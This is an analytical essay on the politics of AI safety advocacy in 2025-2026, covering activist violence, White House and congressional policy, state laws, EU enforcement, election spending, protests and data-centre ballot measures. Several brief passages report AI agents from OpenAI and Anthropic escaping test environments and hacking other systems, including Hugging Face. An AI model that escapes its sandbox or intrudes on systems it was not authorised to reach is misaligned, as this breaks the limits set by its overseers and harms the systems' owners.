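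In November 2025, OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices over a possible threat from an early Stop AI activist. Early reports described it as a threat he had made himself. Morgan (2026) gives a fuller account. At a planning meeting that month, the man objected to the group's move away from its most radical message. He later asked for access to the group's money, and when its leader refused, he hit the leader several times. According to the leader, he also said the "non-violence ship" had sailed for him. He apologised, but Stop AI expelled him, and he then disappeared and missed a court date.

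A member of Stop AI called the police as a precaution to say that the man might be a danger to people working at AI companies, and the call led to the lockdown. Members say they knew of no specific threat. Stop AI and PauseAI both condemned violence. The man was still missing in late February 2026.

The second case was an actual attack. In the early hours of 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and set fire to a gate. Less than an hour later, according to the authorities, a 20-year-old man from Texas went to OpenAI's headquarters and threatened to burn it down and kill the people inside. Nobody was hurt. Associated Press' *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home charged* (2026) reports that he was carrying a document about human extinction from AI. State prosecutors charged him with two counts of attempted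 murder and attempted arson, and he also faces federal charges.

He has pleaded not guilty to attempted murder. His lawyer called the case "a property crime at best", according to Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026), and has since said that the defendant was suffering from acute psychosis. In July, a judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026).

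PauseAI and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, both condemned the violence. PauseAI said the suspect had no role in the organisation but had joined its online forum about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. None explicitly called for violence, though one had been flagged as ambiguous. The Center for AI Safety had already parted ways with John Sherman, its new director of public engagement, after clips emerged of him telling podcast listeners that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the labs. Sherman said he regretted the wording.

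Neither incident was assertive action, because neither made it more likely that any official would lose office. Both could still cause some of the harms in the table. The federal prosecutor promised to treat the firebombing as domestic terrorism, and opponents can use the suspect's forum messages to link lawful campaigners to the attack. The prompt condemnations counter this by helping the public tell the groups apart.

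The accounts of these two incidents report no measured effect on public opinion or policy, and none of the protest experiments described above concerned AI. The only evidence of how people reacted to the attack is anecdotal. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* quotes social media users from outside the AI world who joked about the firebombing or offered to support the suspect's bail fund. These comments show that some people approved, but not how many, or whether anyone changed their mind about regulating AI.

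## How unfavourable is the politics of AI safety at the end of 2026?

Harder pressure carries risks, and whether AI safety advocates need to take them depends on which officials already agree with them. The governments that make rules for advanced AI differ a great deal. The table applies the model's tests to four of them as of early December 2026 and also covers public opinion, which the joint-effect model treats as essential.

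| Venue | Governing officials | Relevant agency | Structural obstacles | Public opinion | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **White House** | Oppose binding rules and state laws; accept voluntary testing | A small testing institute that is losing its independence | None | Favours rules, but AI decided few votes | Hostile |
| **Congress from January 2027** | Democratic majorities promise rules, and some Republicans agree | The same institute, though Congress can fund it better | None, but a bill must survive a veto | As above | Divided, leaning favourable |
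| **States** | Supportive in California, New York and Illinois; bills failed in Utah, Florida and Virginia | Varies; California will soon certify outside evaluators | None | As above, with strong local votes against data centres | Divided, with a few favourable states |
| **European Union** | The Commission is preparing to enforce its rules | Strong legal powers since August 2026 | Voters do not elect the Commission | Not strongly polarised | Favourable |

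"None" refers to the two barriers counted in the pension studies, which are the denial of voting rights and parties run on patronage. Neither seriously hinders AI campaigners in the United States.

### The White House

Joe Biden's 2023 executive order required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. Donald Trump revoked it in January 2025. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) still lists the end of Biden's "overreaching and harmful AI policies" among Trump's achievements.

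The administration then moved against state AI laws. In 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on them, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. According to Roll Call's *Trump pledges executive action to counter state AI laws* (2025), the White House next pushed for a pause on such laws in the annual defence bill, again without success. On 11 December 2025, Trump signed an executive order directing the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state laws that were more than "minimally burdensome". He also threatened to restrict broadband money and other grants to states with AI laws. The White House said it would spare laws against fraud and laws protecting consumers and children.

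This was itself a threat to sanction state governments, and at first the administration did little to make it believable. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) found no indication that, by mid-June, the administration had sued a state over an AI law or withheld any money.

*White House offers to trade state AI preemption* (Stan, 2026) describes talks in June 2026 between the White House and key senators on a three-year block on state AI regulation. In return, Congress would pass the Kids Online Safety Act, the NO FAKES Act (which targets unauthorised digital copies of people) and an age-verification rule. Marsha Blackburn, the Tennessee Republican who was finalising the text, had helped lead the Senate revolt against preemption a year earlier. Her role suggests that the administration could win over some opponents of preemption by offering them something they wanted.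 But none of the three measures addressed catastrophic risks from AI, so advocates worried about those risks would have lost state laws on the subject without gaining federal ones.

The administration does take one AI risk, hacking, seriously. On 2 June, Trump signed an order for government reviews of advanced models, less than two weeks after he had postponed a signing ceremony for a similar policy (O'Brien 2026, *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*). Companies can choose whether to take part, as the law firm Taft notes in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

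#### After the cyber incidents

In July, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into a system at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. PYMNTS reported in August that Democrats and Trump allies such as Steve Bannon had criticised Trump's reliance on voluntary reviews. On 13 September, Trump acknowledged a need for some regulation. According to PBS News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026), he gave no specifics and blamed unnamed "negative forces" for the warnings about AI.

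On 29 September Trump signed another executive order and an accord with six AI companies. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Axios reporter Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Five days later, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The force also includes Vice President JD Vance and the Treasury secretary, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026).

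The incidents therefore moved the White House from dismantling oversight to arranging it on terms the companies accept. Advocates who want more voluntary testing may find some sympathy there, but those who want binding rules face a hostile government. The threat of losing an election is also a weak constraint on Trump, because he cannot run for president again, though it still applies to Republicans who hope to succeed him.

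### The federal testing institute

The US government tests AI models at the Commerce Department's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. In April the administration hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the centre has had no permanent head since. It has also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

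CAISSI is also losing independence. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House and answer to the president's science and cybersecurity advisers. Some critics fear that the White House will alter or mute the centre's findings to please the industry. Others argue that being closer to Trump could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Both could happen, which would make CAISSI more capable but no more useful to the movement.

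CAISSI would score close to 0 on the pension studies' measure of rule-making power, since developers can decline its tests. The federal bodies with more power are in defence and intelligence, and they have a different mission and do not necessarily share the movement's aims. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the earliest deadlines in the June order are for securing the government's own defence and national security networks, and the order links this work to keeping American leadership in AI.

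### Congress before the election

The most detailed proposal came from two members of the House, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, Massachusetts Democrat. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes the 269-page draft they released in June. It had two main parts for developers of advanced models:

- **New duties.** Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish a safety framework covering "catastrophic risk", which meant a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or injuries or over $1 billion in property damage. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day.
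- **Preemption.** For three years, states could not enforce laws that specifically regulate how companies develop AI models. They could still regulate how people use or deploy them.

Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois, and that state attorneys general could enforce the federal standards. Brad Carson, who heads Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the draft turned a floor for state laws into a federal ceiling. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI liked its attention to catastrophic risk but opposed preemption. The objection to preemption is strongest if federal rules turn out weak, or if the technology changes faster than Congress can update them. A federal law much tougher than the state laws could be a gain for the movement even if it replaced them.

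Several other bills had sponsors from both parties. One, by Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep a way to shut them down (Giella, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*, 2026). Republican senator Josh Hawley wants mandatory monitoring instead of Trump's voluntary reviews (Roll Call, *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI*, 2026).

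Few of these proposals got far. In September the Senate blocked a shutdown bill by John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican. CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026) reports that some House Democrats asked the speaker that month to delay the recess until members had passed AI safeguards. The outgoing Congress was closer to indifferent than hostile, since it had refused to override state laws but had not replaced them with anything.

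### What the November election changed

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November. The next morning, with some races undecided, Hashim (2026) wrote in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that they might hold 56 Senate seats and as many as 261 House seats.

Trahan says the strongest rules she once hoped for are now a minimum. She is rewriting the FRONTIER Act, a bill she and Obernolte introduced in the summer. The new version would give independent evaluators access inside the largest AI companies, require developers to report near misses as well as serious incidents, and let the government pause a model if its developer failed to control a catastrophic risk (Trahan, *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, 2026). Greg Casar, the head of the Congressional Progressive Caucus, sees the midterm vote as the first sign of "a much bigger AI earthquake",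 and Senator Ed Markey joked that printing all the Democrats' subpoenas would take new forests (Newsroom America, *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms*, 2026).

The clearest change is that Democratic leaders will decide which bills get a vote in Congress, so they can block a preemption bill that contains no safety rules. Franzen (2026), in *What the Democratic 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*, adds that they can investigate the administration, block its nominees and bargain over spending. They could use spending negotiations to ask for more money for CAISSI.

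Passing a strong law is harder. Most bills need 60 votes to get through the Senate, so with 56 seats the Democrats would need four Republicans. Before the election, Trump promised to become "Mr. Veto" if his party lost its majority. If he vetoed a bill, Congress would need two-thirds of each chamber to override him, which is 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. With the seat counts above and no Democratic defections, that would take 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives.

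Hashim expects a law stronger than the FRONTIER Act to pass in early 2027, with mandatory testing, government approval of the most powerful models and narrower preemption. He thinks Trump might sign it, because the defeat could discredit his advisers and because AI companies are softening their opposition. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) expects the threat of a veto to favour lighter rules. His prediction may be more accurate, since Trump has so far preferred voluntary arrangements each time he has acted.

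The new majority could also lose interest. Haven (2026), in *Democrats Have A Mandate. They Can't Repeat Congress's Tech Governance Failures*, warns that members of both parties have tended to give in to the technology industry's money, access and warnings about the economy. The journalist Casey Newton recalls that Congress passed no meaningful regulation of social media companies despite years of anger at them after 2016.

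By Amenta and Elliott's standard, the federal government in 2027 would probably not count as friendly, because the Democrats do not hold the presidency. It therefore resembles the states without Democratic control, where assertive action did best in 1936–38. But party is a less reliable guide to AI policy than it was to pensions, because several Republicans have sponsored AI safety bills.

### Do voters care enough to punish anyone?

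Most Americans say they want AI to be more tightly controlled. An AP-NORC poll in October 2026 found that most adults think it is developing too fast. Steinhauser's group polled voters just before the election and reports that 81 percent wanted candidates who support AI safety. That figure probably overstates how much they cared, since few people would tell a pollster that they prefer a candidate who opposes safety. But the support does come from both parties. Michigan Public's *Trump wants a deadlocked Congress to move on AI* (2026) cites Vanderbilt University polling in which even more Republicans than Democrats favoured regulating AI.

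Politicians have more reason to fear people who would change their vote over AI than people who only agree with a pollster. The evidence on whether AI changed votes is mixed. Trahan cites exit polls in which voters said AI and data centres were a major factor in how they voted for Congress. Hashim, who is optimistic about new laws, thinks AI decided few votes outside certain local races and ballot measures. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) says AI was rarely the headline issue of the campaign. Newton puts high prices, the conflict with Iran and corruption ahead of it. These accounts are compatible, because a voter who calls AI a major factor might have voted the same way anyway for other reasons.

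Data centres are the exception. Voters in 10 states decided more than 40 local measures on them, and Trahan says they chose limits in all but one case. In Texas, Gina Hinojosa unseated Governor Greg Abbott after calling for an immediate moratorium on new data centres. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown beat Senator Jon Husted, whom he had called "the face of data centers". These results show that AI can move people to vote when it involves data centres near their homes, but they are much weaker evidence of whether the same people would punish a senator for voting against independent safety audits.

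Still, officials may overestimate the risk of being punished. Some Democrats mentioned AI in their victory speeches. If Republicans who lost seats, or nearly did, also come to believe AI hurt them, safety advocates will have more leverage than the number of votes AI changed would justify.

### The states

In the United States, the governments most favourable to AI safety are those of a few states. California's frontier AI law has been in force since January 2026, and the state will soon certify independent evaluators to work with AI developers. New York has the RAISE Act, and its governor wants to build on it. Illinois now requires annual independent safety audits, under a bill its legislature passed almost unanimously. These laws also have effects outside the three states, because many of the leading developers are based in California.

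Other states are less receptive. In Utah, Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator, proposed a bill covering only developers that use at least 10^26 calculations to train a model, with penalties capped at $1 million. The Next Web (2026) quotes the White House calling it "an unfixable bill", and the bill failed in the state senate. In Florida, AI protections stalled after the Trump administration reportedly opposed them, even though they were a priority of the Republican governor, Ron DeSantis.

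Democrats are not reliable allies either. Pluribus News reports that Virginia's Democratic majority shelved or killed more than a dozen AI bills in 2026.

The White House seems to have the most influence in states where Republicans govern. Axios' *White House leans on GOP states over AI rules* (2026) describes White House officials pressing legislators in several states to change their bills. This was difficult for Republicans who supported AI rules but did not want to cross the president. Legislators in Illinois had much less to fear from him. How favourable a state's politics are to AI safety therefore depends partly on whether its legislators need the president's goodwill.

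### The European Union

The European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce the AI Act against makers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. The Next Web reported in August that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict their access to the European market and fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission plans formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly starting that month, over AI agents that left their test environments and hacked other systems.

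The Commission is the only body in the table that has strong powers and appears to want to use them. Under the prescription, limited pressure should be enough there, such as submitting evidence and supporting its investigators. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers such tests, so the planned investigations may not lead to fines. If the Commission became unwilling to act, advocates would have trouble threatening it. Europeans elect the European Parliament and their national governments but not the commissioners, so any electoral threat would have to go through the Parliament or those governments, and American groups could not make one at all.

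### Which of the hard policy areas does AI resemble?

AI shares features with two of the four kinds of issue on which Amenta and colleagues expect movements to struggle. One is military matters. The White House describes AI as a race with China, and it chose the director of national intelligence to lead its new AI body. Giugni's point that other countries limit what a government can concede also applies.

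The other is issues that draw powerful opponents because a lot of money is at stake. AI companies are spending trillions of dollars, according to ABC News, and Smith reports that technology shares lost $2.5 trillion in the days after the election. Opponents can blame losses like these on officials who support new rules, which raises c.

AI fits the other two kinds less well. Opinions on it do not yet follow the country's deepest political divisions, and although many people want rules, few seem to care enough to vote on the issue.

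How closely AI resembles a hard case also depends on what the movement demands. A campaign against a data centre is similar to a local fight over a nuclear plant. A campaign to stop the most advanced training runs while China continues is closer to the demands of the peace movement, the least successful of the three movements Giugni studied. Audits and incident reports fall between the two, since they impose costs on companies but let the race continue. A legislator could support them without having to explain why the United States should slow down alone.

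## What has pressure on AI policymakers achieved so far?

Since 2025, people who want tighter limits on AI have pressured officials by fighting a federal ban on state AI laws, spending money on elections, protesting outside AI companies and opposing data centres in their own towns. The ban failed, and nearly all the local votes on data centres went against the industry. But a legislator who votes the way a movement wants may have planned to do so anyway. A victory is good evidence of influence only if officials faced a credible threat of loss and nothing else explains what they did.

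### The 2025 ban on state AI laws

In May 2025 the House passed Trump's main tax and spending bill with a clause that would have stopped states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025) names the White House technology advisers Michael Kratsios and David Sacks among the clause's supporters and calls it the top priority for companies including Microsoft and Meta. In the Senate, Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, backed a version that would have put federal internet grants at risk.

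According to Axios (2025), some Republicans objected because they valued their own states' AI laws, and others because of the grants. The Markup (2025) reports that the dissenters also cited deepfakes, jobs and the rights of state governments. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee agreed a compromise with Cruz that would have halved the length of the ban and spared some laws protecting children and performers, but she dropped it about a day later. EPIC's *Senate Overwhelmingly Votes to Strike AI State Law Moratorium* (2025) reports that she then became a lead sponsor, along with the Democrat Maria Cantwell and the Republican Susan Collins, of an amendment that deleted the entire ban. The Senate adopted it 99 to 1 at about 4:30 a.m. on 1 July.

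That margin greatly exaggerates the opposition. Cruz voted to delete his own provision, and only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep it. The Markup counts just a handful of Republican dissenters. But together with the Democrats they were enough to win, and the other senators didn't have much reason to go on record for a provision that was going to fail.

#### Who could make Republican leaders worse off?

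The leaders' immediate risk was losing the whole bill, on which Trump had staked his domestic agenda. According to Inside Privacy, the Senate passed it 51 to 50, with Vice President JD Vance breaking the tie, and the House passed it 218 to 214 two days later. Any Republican senator who voted yes could have defeated the bill by voting no.

Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia, a House Republican, made the threat openly. She had voted for the bill in May and then said she had not known about the clause. CNN's *US Senate votes to strike controversial AI regulation moratorium* (2025) reports that she warned she would vote no if the Senate kept it. On the final count, the bill would still have passed 217 to 215 if she alone had switched, but one more defector would have produced a tie, which defeats a bill in the House. The leaders could not know how many others would follow her. Giving up a side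 provision was a small loss compared with the risk of losing the bill, and Luders expects a target to give way in that situation.

The outside groups mattered mainly because they encouraged those few Republicans. In late June, seventeen Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, wrote to congressional leaders asking them to remove the clause. After that letter, a Republican senator who voted against the White House's advisers could say they were defending the party's states. Child-safety groups attacked the clause because it threatened state laws protecting children online. When Blackburn abandoned the compromise, she said it could let technology companies keep exploiting children.

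The influence of conservative voters is harder to trace. Activists such as Steve Bannon campaigned against the ban, and Blackburn, who announced a run for governor about five weeks after the vote, had a reason to care what Republican primary voters in Tennessee thought. But she had also sponsored child-safety legislation for years, and musicians in her state worry about AI copies of their voices. She had criticised the ban before she made the deal with Cruz. She resembled the official in the earlier example who nearly agreed already, rather than the one who needed a very large threat.

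#### A defensive victory

Opponents of the ban were defending existing laws, so the many points at which a bill can be blocked in the American system helped them for once. Quartz notes that Congress twice failed to pass a ban within five months in 2025, even though AI and technology companies spent $50 million on federal lobbying in the first nine months of that year.

Catastrophic risk from AI was not the coalition's main concern. In a statement on the Senate Commerce Committee's website, for example, Cantwell praised state laws on robocalls, deepfakes and self-driving vehicles. A coalition with this many motives can win a vote on whether to keep state laws and then split over what should replace them. Blackburn's talks with the White House a year later were an early sign of such a split.

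### Money in the 2026 elections

The AI industry responded to the defeat with its own electoral threat. Leading the Future is a network of super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. It launched in August 2025 with around $100 million and supports light regulation under a single national law that overrides state laws. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that the network's biggest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife.

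*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) traces the method to Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that spent tens of millions of dollars on the 2024 elections. The method is to build a very large fund, punish candidates who oppose the rules the industry wants, and reward friends in both parties. This is assertive action, but by an industry against the people who want to regulate it.

A rival network, Public First, supports candidates who favour stronger safeguards. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that the AI company Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First's associated nonprofit, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and some of its researchers gave to Public First's super PACs. Sledge notes that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending the company's money on elections. Public First is a poor example of a political movement as Amenta and colleagues define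 one, because much of its money comes from a company that the safeguards would govern and from people who work there. Its results are better evidence of what well-funded allies can do than of what volunteers can do.

Safety groups outspent the industry side, according to figures from Gage, who runs an advocacy group called the Higher Ground Institute. Using federal election records up to 6 November, she counts $72.3 million spent by AI-focused super PACs, with $44.4 million from groups favouring more regulation and $27.9 million from the industry side. Stan uses a different tracker and gives a total of $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. The two largest networks said they had raised more than $200 million by the summer, more than twice either total, according to CNBC (2026).

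#### Alex Bores's primary

Leading the Future chose Alex Bores as its main target. Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, co-wrote the RAISE Act, the state's AI safety law, and was running for an open congressional seat in Manhattan. The network spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. He lost the Democratic primary on 23 June to Micah Lasher, another Assembly member. City & State (2026) put the margin at roughly four percentage points.

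The four-point margin was small enough that $8 million of attacks may have decided the race, but Lasher had other advantages. Jerry Nadler, the retiring congressman, and Governor Kathy Hochul had endorsed him. A super PAC backed by Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor, spent $10 million promoting him, according to NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary*. The attacks also helped Bores in one way. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) says that he became nationally prominent as the network's top target, which a state legislator would have been unlikely to achieve otherwise.

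The industry removed a legislator it disliked, but voters replaced him with someone who had also campaigned on AI safety. If the aim was to show other politicians that supporting AI rules would end their careers, the result did not show that clearly. Bores had warned that the spending would deter other legislators, according to an Associated Press story in Newsday (2026). Some may well have kept quiet, and bills that legislators decided not to write are hard to count. But after November, Lori Trahan began strengthening her federal bill, and Scott Wiener, who wrote California's frontier AI law, won a seat in the House.

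Meanwhile, the industry became more cautious. Sledge found that by late October, the AI networks had put only 5 percent of their direct spending into contested general-election races. Sam Altman said that month that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

#### The general election

Leading the Future entered three competitive general-election races and lost all of them. The most expensive was South Carolina's Senate race, where it spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican Darline Graham, according to Stan. Annie Andrews, the Democrat who beat her, called her "Data Center Darline." Public First did better, but mostly with Democrats. The table includes only the candidates Gage names, so it leaves out the industry network's other wins, which came in safe seats.

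| Network | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| **Leading the Future** (industry) | 1 won, 0 lost | 0 won, 3 lost |
| **Public First** (safety) | 4 won, 0 lost | 1 won, 4 lost |

Predictions based only on each candidate's party would have been right in 12 of these 13 races. The exception was Nebraska senator Pete Ricketts, whom Public First had supported in his primary. Predicting that the safety side would always win would have been right in 8 races. In Florida's 25th district, the industry-backed Democrat, Jared Moskowitz, beat the safety-backed Republican, Scott Singer. Wiener's win is also weaker evidence of the AI networks' influence, because a Republican was never likely to win his San Francisco seat.

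Two other groups tried to punish candidates they saw as friendly to the AI industry. Tomorrow Together, run by former Democratic campaign staff, had six targets, and Guardrails Alliance, funded partly by AI workers and teachers' unions, had five. All of them lost. Supporters can describe this as 11 out of 11, but both groups count Senator Jon Husted of Ohio, so there were only ten targets. Nine were Republicans in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, and Gage warns that the effect of the spending is hard to separate from that of the Democratic wave. The tenth was Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman from Los Angeles. The wave cannot explain his defeat, but that does not prove that the spending caused it.

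*Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that cryptocurrency groups spent more than $64 million trying to defeat Husted's opponent, Sherrod Brown. Since that much money did not prevent Husted's loss, the much smaller sum AI campaigners spent probably didn't cause it.

#### Did the money make politicians afraid?

A super PAC's influence depends partly on its reputation for winning, which networks can inflate by supporting candidates who are going to win anyway. Fairshake advertised a success rate of about 92 percent, but *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows that it won all 74 races in which its candidate was the clear or likely favourite and only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. White argues that such groups get much of their power over Congress from legislators' fear of them, and that they now have much less of that power.

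If so, the 2026 results lowered c, the loss that opponents can inflict on an official who agrees to regulation. That could help AI safety advocates even if their own spending changed no result, because a senator who watched the industry lose the races where it spent the most has less reason to fear voting for audits.

The evidence is more mixed that p rose on the other side, so that officials now expect punishment for refusing regulation. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) counts 136 federal and governors' races with advertising about holding technology companies to account, compared with only two such ads from 2020 to 2024. The group campaigns against the big technology companies and wrote before the vote, so it had an interest in presenting the message as effective. It reasonably points out that campaigns usually test a message before paying to broadcast it. But it also found that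 the most common themes were the cost of living and corruption, and that only some candidates warned about the dangers of AI.

Some Republicans took the results as a warning. Two days after the election defeat, Spicer (2026), Trump's first press secretary, argued in *Republicans lost the AI argument in 2026* that the party had lost ground on AI safety and should write Trump's voluntary accord with AI companies into law before 2028. Such a law might be weak, but a loyal Republican was recommending binding rules and gave the election as his reason. Spicer no longer holds office, so his article shows how one strategist read the result, not how any senator will vote.

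The new Congress does not meet until January, so electoral pressure has so far changed who holds office without producing a federal law.

### Hunger strikes and marches

Protest by AI safety activists has involved far less money and far fewer people. In September 2025 a handful of activists in the San Francisco Bay Area, Britain and India went on hunger strike against the development of superintelligent AI. Michael Trazzi spent a week without food outside Google DeepMind's offices in London. He wanted its chief executive to say publicly that the company would stop developing more powerful models if its competitors did too. Trazzi told Transformer that a one-day protest does not put pressure on a company, and that activists have to come every day, "actually being annoying".

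The hunger strikers targeted the companies and did not ask governments to act. DeepMind faced some embarrassment and the risk that a striker would fall seriously ill outside its offices. No official stood to lose anything, so the strike was not assertive action, and it was not really disruptive either, because the strikers blocked nothing. It put at most limited, indirect pressure on policymakers. Trazzi cited media and online coverage as a sign of public support, but Transformer reports no concession from any company.

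In the Belgian experiments, politicians responded much more to the number of protesters than to their commitment. A hunger strike shows extraordinary commitment, but by very few people. The comparison is loose, because a person starving in public may affect people quite differently from a promise to march again, which was the sign of commitment in the experiments. Still, a legislator learns little about how many voters care about AI from a protest by three or four people.

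Low turnout has been a persistent problem. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has said that her group's protests are often very small because people who understand AI safety "tend to not like protesting". The San Francisco march in March 2026 gave activists a chance to show more support in the city where OpenAI and Anthropic are based. But it took place across the country from Congress, and the marchers could not credibly threaten to unseat any particular legislator.

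The planned march on Washington would at least be aimed at the people who write federal law. Its organisers have asked supporters to pledge to attend if 100,000 people do the same. This condition protects the movement from an embarrassing turnout, but it also means supporters can pledge for years without a march. Even 100,000 people would be far fewer than attended the first Tea Party rallies. Those rallies were also spread across the country, in places where local chapters could later work against particular members of Congress. A march on Washington would still be limited pressure unless the marchers went home and did similar work there.

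Quieter forms of limited pressure have achieved more. Transformer credits advocates working inside government and expert circles with influencing Biden's 2023 executive order, the creation of Britain's AI Security Institute and the testing requirements in the EU's AI Act. These governments were sympathetic, which fits the prescription, and they might have done much of this without being asked.

### Opposition to data centres

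Local campaigns against data centres have the strongest record of the four. These buildings house the computers that train and run AI models, and use large amounts of electricity and often water. On 3 November 2026, voters in 10 states considered 41 local measures to restrict data centres, according to the CNBC report quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry won only one of these votes, in Harwood, North Dakota.

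*Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) found that citizens, rather than elected officials, had started more than half of the local ballot measures on data centres it covered. Across all the measures, 77 percent of voters opposed data-centre development. In Ohio, which held almost 20 of the votes, a campaign called Conserve Ohio helped ten cities and villages propose charter changes. All ten passed, some with over 70 percent of the vote.

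Measures like these threaten developers with the loss of a site, and they don't need officials' agreement, just as Colorado's pension campaigners didn't need their legislature's in 1936. They take away a council's power to approve a data centre, even if the council wants the tax revenue. Voters have also removed some officials who had that power at state level. Georgia's Public Service Commission, which has five elected members, regulates electricity prices. Democrats took two of its seats in 2025, after a campaign about rising bills in which data centres became a central issue. They took a third in 2026, which gave them control of the commission for the first time since 1996 (Ruddock, 2026, *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*).

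Politicians running for higher office have adopted the issue. Keisha Lance Bottoms and Hannah Pingree, the incoming governors of Georgia and Maine, have both called for a pause on new data centers. In Texas, Senator-elect James Talarico wants to end their sales-tax exemption, which one research group expects to cost the state about $3.3 billion. Hendrix (2026), in *Democrats Target AI, Data Centers, Elon Musk and Big Tech*, collected victory speeches on the same theme, including one in which Brown said he does not work for data centers.

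Most of these politicians were challengers or candidates for open seats. They may have taken up the cause because they agreed with it, or because it was an obvious way to attack the party in power. It would be stronger evidence if an incumbent who had welcomed data centres turned against them after a local defeat. Ruddock also cautions that a single issue rarely decides a state or national race. In Georgia, a nuclear plant that went far over budget had also pushed up electricity bills, and Democrats were gaining almost everywhere in 2026.

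The local measures are more secure, because voters were asked only about data centres. With 77 percent opposed to them, most of these measures would probably have passed regardless of how the final weeks of campaigning went. The organisers contributed mainly by getting the question on the ballot, which changed the outcome in towns where the council would never have put it there.

#### Does this pressure make AI safer?

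Most of the voters were not trying to make AI safer. Mahoney describes anger over electricity bills and pollution, and a longer fight by Black environmental groups over who has to live next to industrial sites. An organiser in northern Florida told him that people brought up utility bills and data centres at almost every door. The voters could get everything they wanted without making the most powerful AI models any less dangerous.

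Local bans could reduce the risk if enough towns passed them to slow the growth of computing power, and with it the training of more powerful models. Forty towns are unlikely to be enough, because developers can build in the next county, in a friendlier state or abroad. A statewide pause in Georgia would matter more than a ban in Granville, Ohio, but it would not require companies to test their models or report accidents.

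The votes may help safety advocates indirectly, by convincing officials that AI can cost them elections. But the votes could also give politicians an easy way to satisfy the public. A senator who votes for lower electricity bills and against tax breaks can say that he stood up to the AI companies while opposing independent audits. Some AI safety supporters distrust the alliance for another reason. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works for an AI company, told Transformer that the two sides have trouble agreeing even on basic facts, such as how much data-centre water use matters.

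### Which pressure had a real sanction behind it?

| Pressure | Who could lose what | Was the threat credible? | What followed | Main rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Fight over the 2025 ban** | Republican leaders could lose Trump's tax bill | Yes, because the margins were tiny | The Senate removed the ban | The decisive Republicans already had doubts |
| **Election spending** | Candidates could lose office | Partly, in close races | Seats changed hands, but no federal law yet | The Democratic wave |
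| **Hunger strikes and marches** | Companies could face embarrassment | Hardly | Some press attention | Little change to explain |
| **Data-centre campaigns** | Developers could lose sites, and officials their seats | Yes | 40 local measures went against the industry | The public already disliked data centres |

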